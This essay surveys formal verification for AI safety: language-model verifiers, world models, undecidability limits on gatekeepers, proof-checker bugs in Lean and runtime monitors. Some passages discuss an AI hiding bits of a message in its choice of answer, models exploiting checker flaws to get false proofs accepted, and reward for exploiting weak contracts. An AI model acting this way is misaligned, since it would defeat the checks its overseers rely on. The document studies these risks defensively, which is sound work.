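One way to avoid the trouble of translation is to let a language model judge compliance with a rule in ordinary language. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tried this on memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Their system, NLForge, starts with functions that call no others. For each one, a language model writes down what callers must guarantee, for example that "p must not have been previously freed", and what the function does in return. The model then uses these notes to check the function's callers.

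Li and Song compared NLForge with conventional verification tools on 2,786 cases from an international software verification competition. Their paper defines a positive result as a program that satisfies the property, but its scoring and discussion only make sense if a positive result is a program with a bug. The table follows the second definition:

| | NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CPAchecker (conventional) |
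|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 1,262 | 1,174 |
| Bugs missed | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 354 | 0 |
| Safe programs recognised | 1,166 | 1,365 |
| No answer | 0 | 247 |

NLForge found more bugs and always gave an answer. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the competition's formula, as Li and Song give it, a tool gains 1 point for finding a bug and 2 for recognising a safe program, and loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug. On these cases CPAchecker would score 3,904 and NLForge −2,198, which is lower than the zero a tool would score by never answering.

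In a comparison on most of the same cases, three models missed 216 bugs with notes on each function and 301 when they read the whole program at once. But false alarms rose from 863 to 948 with the notes.

The main loss is formal proof, because NLForge's "safe" verdict is a model's opinion, and in four cases it was wrong without any warning. Nobody can verify that opinion with a small, trusted checker, as they could a formal proof. When a verdict is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the prose was ambiguous. Li and Song accept these limits and present such systems as support for human decisions.

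Memory safety is also an easy test for prose, because programmers already agree on what it means to release memory. A model asked whether a driver "endangered" the car behind in case 1 would still have to apply one of the two readings, and it might apply the other the next day. But prose is flexible, so a model could take account of ice on the road or a learner driver behind, even if nobody had written a formula for either. A prose rule is therefore useful as a second check on a car that has already passed the formal one, particularly when reviewing recorded drives, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

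### A test using decided cases

Courts have already ruled on some of the situations that people argue about when they turn laws into logic. Rizaldi and colleagues cite German decisions from 1954 and 1992 on endangering traffic while overtaking. Researchers could collect such rulings and reconstruct the speeds and distances. They could then give half of the cases and the text of the law to three groups: lawyers working with engineers, language models that write formulas, and language models that judge directly from the prose. They could use the other half, with the rulings hidden, to measure how often each group's verdicts match the courts'.

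Court cases mostly involve drives that ended badly, so the test would also need ordinary drives. A solver could generate situations in which the groups' formulas disagree, like the two in the table, and several traffic judges could independently rule on each.

The judges' agreement with each other would set the standard for the formula. If they agreed in 95 per cent of cases, a formula that matched their majority almost as often would be about as faithful as the rule allows, while a match of only 80 per cent would mean the translation was at fault. If the judges themselves agreed in only 80 per cent of cases, a better translator would not help much, and legislators would need to decide what "endangered" means before anyone could program the rule into a car.

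Researchers could use the same cases to test the checks. They would plant known errors in correct formulas, such as a reversed condition, a missing exception or a wrong braking rate, and count how many of the errors each check finds and how many correct formulas it rejects. An error that every check misses would be especially informative, because a company using the same checks on a real car would miss it too.

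## What a proof of safety leaves uncovered

Even if a formula requires exactly what people want, a proof that a car satisfies it depends on a model of the road, the software that checks the proof and the computer in the car. It is also mathematically impossible for any reliable method of certifying programs to certify every safe one.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues build Guaranteed Safe AI from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and critics have mostly attacked the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that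 a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, which means that about 80 per cent would remain even if the software were perfect.

His other objections concern what a model would have to contain. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that precisely predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data on the starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

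Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He argued that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. Another commenter objected that nobody could work out from the basic laws how water freezes under pressure, so engineers rely on higher-level measurements. This is a fair objection to the claim about physical laws, since a verifier cannot use laws that nobody can compute with. The point about engineering models still holds, because a bridge builder needs reliable formulas for steel, not for subatomic particles.

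On prediction, Omohundro pointed out that a proof does not have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy E is at most 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position, and we can prove this without knowing exactly where it started. The invariant in the braking proof works similarly. A commenter doubted that neural networks have such neat regularities. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still constrain it and prove that it stayed within the constraints.

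Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives a more general reply to the problem of missing data. She proposes a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything the world might do and usually for much that it never does. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which takes far less data than an exact forecast. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could pair with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. She notes that this check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

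The check is much easier than simulating a body, but whether it is sound depends on biology. It covers one way into a cell, and Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A route that no biologist knew about would make the model wrong without changing any step of the proof.

Omohundro and Tegmark had proposed DNA-synthesis machines that come with safety proofs. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that such a machine would only have to refuse sequences missing from an approved list. Engineers could plausibly prove that it does, because the proof would avoid most of the biology. It would not cover the hardest question, whether the approved sequences are harmless, which would be left to the biosafety experts who drew up the list.

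### What a useful model must assume about people

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also argues that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

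Omohundro accepts the first objection for today's large networks. In his proposal, a gatekeeper would check only the proof that comes with each answer, without looking inside the network.

Ammann answers the second objection as Dalrymple and colleagues did, by pointing out that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. She expects the method to suit well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when they defend the method's feasibility, and about the dangers of near-future AI when they argue for its importance. He calls it "risible" to claim that anyone could build overapproximations that are both sound and useful.

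City traffic shows why this is difficult. Suppose a pedestrian on the pavement could run into a car's path within half a second, and the car takes half a second to react before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 15 metres to stop. A pedestrian standing 5 to 15 metres ahead could therefore step out before the car arrives but too late for it to stop. A model that allowed for this would forbid the car to pass anyone at that speed. For the car to be useful, engineers have to assume that pedestrians usually behave more sensibly, and they can only find out how often that is true by observing pedestrians.

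Harm to other people's software raises a similar problem. A commenter under Dickson's post imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an online database and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. The program's owner could prove that it behaves as intended, but to prove that it harms nobody, the owner would need a model of every system it might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

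### Safe programs that no rulebook covers

Certification has limits even when a model describes a program's surroundings perfectly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Unlike the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, these do not rank anything. A rulebook is *checkable* if every program it covers has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Finding the certificate may take any length of time.

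Pérez-Acle considers three rules, and asks whether some procedure could eventually confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, without ever making a mistake:

| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

We can confirm a violation of the first rule by running the program until it opens the safe, but no checkable rulebook can cover every safe program and no unsafe one. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it silently, then opens the safe if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. With such a rulebook, anyone could find out whether the computation finishes by running it while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, since one of the two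 would eventually succeed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every computation.

One example uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. Pérez-Acle's program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an exception. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, and every test he ran, up to a million steps, permitted the program. Nobody can currently certify that the program will never open the safe, because doing so would prove the conjecture. If somebody did prove the conjecture, a rulebook could cover this program but would still miss infinitely many others.

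Two reports that match so far may differ in the next entry, so a match does not establish that the second rule holds. An observer can confirm some leaks, such as two reports with different first entries, but not a leak in which one report stops early, because that report may only be slow. For the third rule, an observer can confirm neither that it holds nor that it has been broken. A thousand answered requests do not establish that the next one will get an answer, and a request that has waited a year may get its answer tomorrow.

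Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a program's compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if some finite record establishes compliance regardless of what the program does later. He advises writing rules in this form where possible, for example by requiring a program to call an audit function before it writes any data. A car maker could replace "never drive off with somebody underneath" with "scan under the car before moving after a collision". A log would show whether the car had complied. But a car whose scan failed to detect the person would also comply, so making a rule easier to confirm can take it further from the goal.

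### Time limits and cautious lists

Real programs usually have time limits, which make the question answerable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can always be right and always be much faster than running the program for T steps.

The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so any verdict that arrives early enough is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight simple gatekeepers, with eight time limits for each. The gatekeeper that ran every program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

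A gatekeeper does not have to judge every program, though. If O is the set of programs it must admit and P is the set of all permitted programs, it needs only a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains everything in O and nothing forbidden. The Linux kernel has a verifier of this kind, called eBPF, which admits only extensions that it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones as a result. The braking controller is cautious in the same way, because it sometimes brakes when the car could safely have waited.

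This supports what Omohundro wrote under Dickson's post, that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs because they can design their systems for verification. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* reports that press summaries presented an earlier theorem, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, as proof that complex AI must have unintended consequences. These theorems rule out a single test that works for every program, but they leave open the possibility of a proof for a particular car.

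In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. This claim, too, is about a universal method. A company can still refuse to install any update until somebody has proved the new version safe, though this would delay or reject some safe updates.

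Accepting only safe answers also leaves an AI free to choose among them, and it could hide a message in that choice. With 1,024 safe answers, the choice can carry ten bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

### How often do the limits matter?

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly permitted none of the shortest unsafe programs but 30.2 per cent of the longest. Extending the test to 16 steps reduced the error for the longest programs to 2.9 per cent, and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program.

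However long the confidentiality test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases analysed, the program published the same endless report at different speeds for the two secrets, so the reports never matched when the test stopped.

Cautious lists can also reject many safe systems. In an exhaustive study of tiny machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those with no forbidden action anywhere in their description. This rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more precise list would have accepted more, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

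Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare in ordinary programs and certain in programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. He does not claim to measure how deployed AI agents behave. AI-written programs may fall between the two. Training rewarded Tan's model for programs that exploited weak contracts, even though exploiting them was not the model's initial goal. If training rewarded every program the gatekeeper failed to reject, it could likewise produce far more difficult programs than random generation does.

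### The software and hardware behind a proof

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that has to work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. It usually includes the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware, and any unverified code that connects the verified program to the outside world.

The operating-system kernel seL4, which controls access to a computer's memory and processor, has an unusually well-documented trusted base, the set of parts that its proof assumes are correct. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C code matched a formal specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program against the C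 code. The project still assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. Its proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels, which let one program learn a secret from how long another takes.

Failures do occur in these unproved parts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols themselves, but the bugs they did find could still crash a server or give users wrong results.

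Kiran Gopinathan's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes a test with a similar outcome, in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in Lean. One theorem proved about it is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Over a weekend, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The bug could make the runtime write data past the end of its allotted memory. The agent also found a way to make lean-zip fail through code outside the proof. Lean's release notes for 14 April 2026 list a fix for the runtime bug.

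More worrying faults appeared in July, in the part of Lean that checks proofs. One let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a contradiction. According to the release notes for 22 July, Patrick Hulin found this fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator, a separate checking tool.

Three days later, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. Openwall (2026), a computer-security project, reports that both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the disproof, and that Gopinathan traced it to another bug in Lean's checker on 28 July. The developers released a fix that day and warned in their notes that the bug could be exploited even with comparator. Nanoda did not share the bug, but an attacker could combine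 the Lean bug with an unrelated one in Nanoda to get a false proof past both checkers.

Somebody had to exploit these flaws deliberately, so they are no reason to distrust honest proofs in Lean. They matter more when the proof comes from an AI that people don't trust, which is how Tegmark and Omohundro would like to use proofs. A model trained to get its proofs accepted would earn the same reward for exploiting such a flaw as for writing an honest proof. Using smaller checkers and several independent ones makes these flaws harder to exploit, but the false disproof got past two checkers.

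When code is translated before it is verified, the translation must also be trusted. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that convert cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems help prove it correct. If a conversion tool misrepresented the Rust code, Lean could accept a valid proof about a different program.

Dickson raises the same problem for physical machines, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a device is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. She accepts that this works only if people can also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

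### Watching for errors while the system runs

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it operates. If measurements differ from what the world model predicts, the monitor can hand control to a simpler and more cautious system. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds considers this an excellent idea but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection is not quite fair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. But the objection is understandable given the word "guaranteed", which another commenter called a misnomer for an approach that serves as one layer of protection among several.

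The warning helps only if it comes early enough. The dry-road braking controller assumes that full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second squared. Suppose rain has reduced this to 4. At 20 metres per second and 54.35 metres from the wall, the controller allows the car to accelerate for another half-second. The car is then travelling at 21 metres per second with 44.1 metres left, exactly enough to stop on a dry road. On the wet road it needs 55.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

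A monitor that measured deceleration would detect the error as soon as the car braked, when the only remaining option was to keep braking. A monitor that could estimate grip from slight wheel slip in normal driving might switch to the wet-road controller earlier. At this speed, that controller has to start braking 65.4 metres from the line, so the switch must happen by then.

Ammann describes a design that builds this requirement into the proof. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simple one stands by. Before each step, a verifier checks whether the simple controller could still return the system to safety over the next few steps. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at once. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run, so short-term predictions are enough. This answers part of Dickson's complaint that guarantees would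 cover only short periods.

Monitors can also enforce some rules that no gatekeeper can certify in advance. A monitor can block every command to open the safe without anyone having to settle whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. But a car cannot block a collision at the last moment in the same way, and its fallback has to be safe in its actual situation. Cruise's robotaxi was following a fallback when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. A monitor would have helped only if it had detected her or enforced Koopman's rule of staying still when in doubt.

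### Evidence from working systems

Hatfield-Dodds writes that he would love to see a demonstration project and is not persuaded by papers full of details. Dickson argues that proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that several would already exist if they were practical. Ammann thinks modelling will soon take much less work because of AI. A working system in one of her preferred domains would test all three positions.

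For example, a team could publish a world model for part of an electrical grid, including the limits that every voltage and load should stay within, and run a verified controller for a year. They would count how often measurements fell outside those limits and compare the cost of running the grid with the cost under an ordinary controller. Both figures are necessary, because a model loose enough to allow anything would never be wrong but would make the controller too cautious to be useful. If the limits held for all 8,760 hours, and the hours were roughly independent, the team could be 95 per cent confident that failures happened less than once in about 2,900 hours. Together with reasonable costs, that would be a strong answer to Hatfield-Dodds, though not enough to trust a grid to the model alone. Frequent failures or very high costs should make Ammann less confident in the method, since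 she chose grids as a good fit for it.

The practical importance of Pérez-Acle's theorem depends on what share of useful programs a cautious gatekeeper rejects. Researchers could train a model to write programs for such a gatekeeper and track that share during training. If it stayed small, the theorem would hardly matter to engineers. If the model increasingly wrote programs whose safety the gatekeeper could not determine, engineers would have to rely more on sandboxes and monitors.

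Repeating Fonseca's study on systems with AI-written proofs could do the same for the trusted base. If most bugs were still in the unverified connecting code, it would make sense to extend the proofs to cover more of it. If attackers regularly got false proofs past the checkers, companies would have much less reason to accept a proof from an AI they did not trust.
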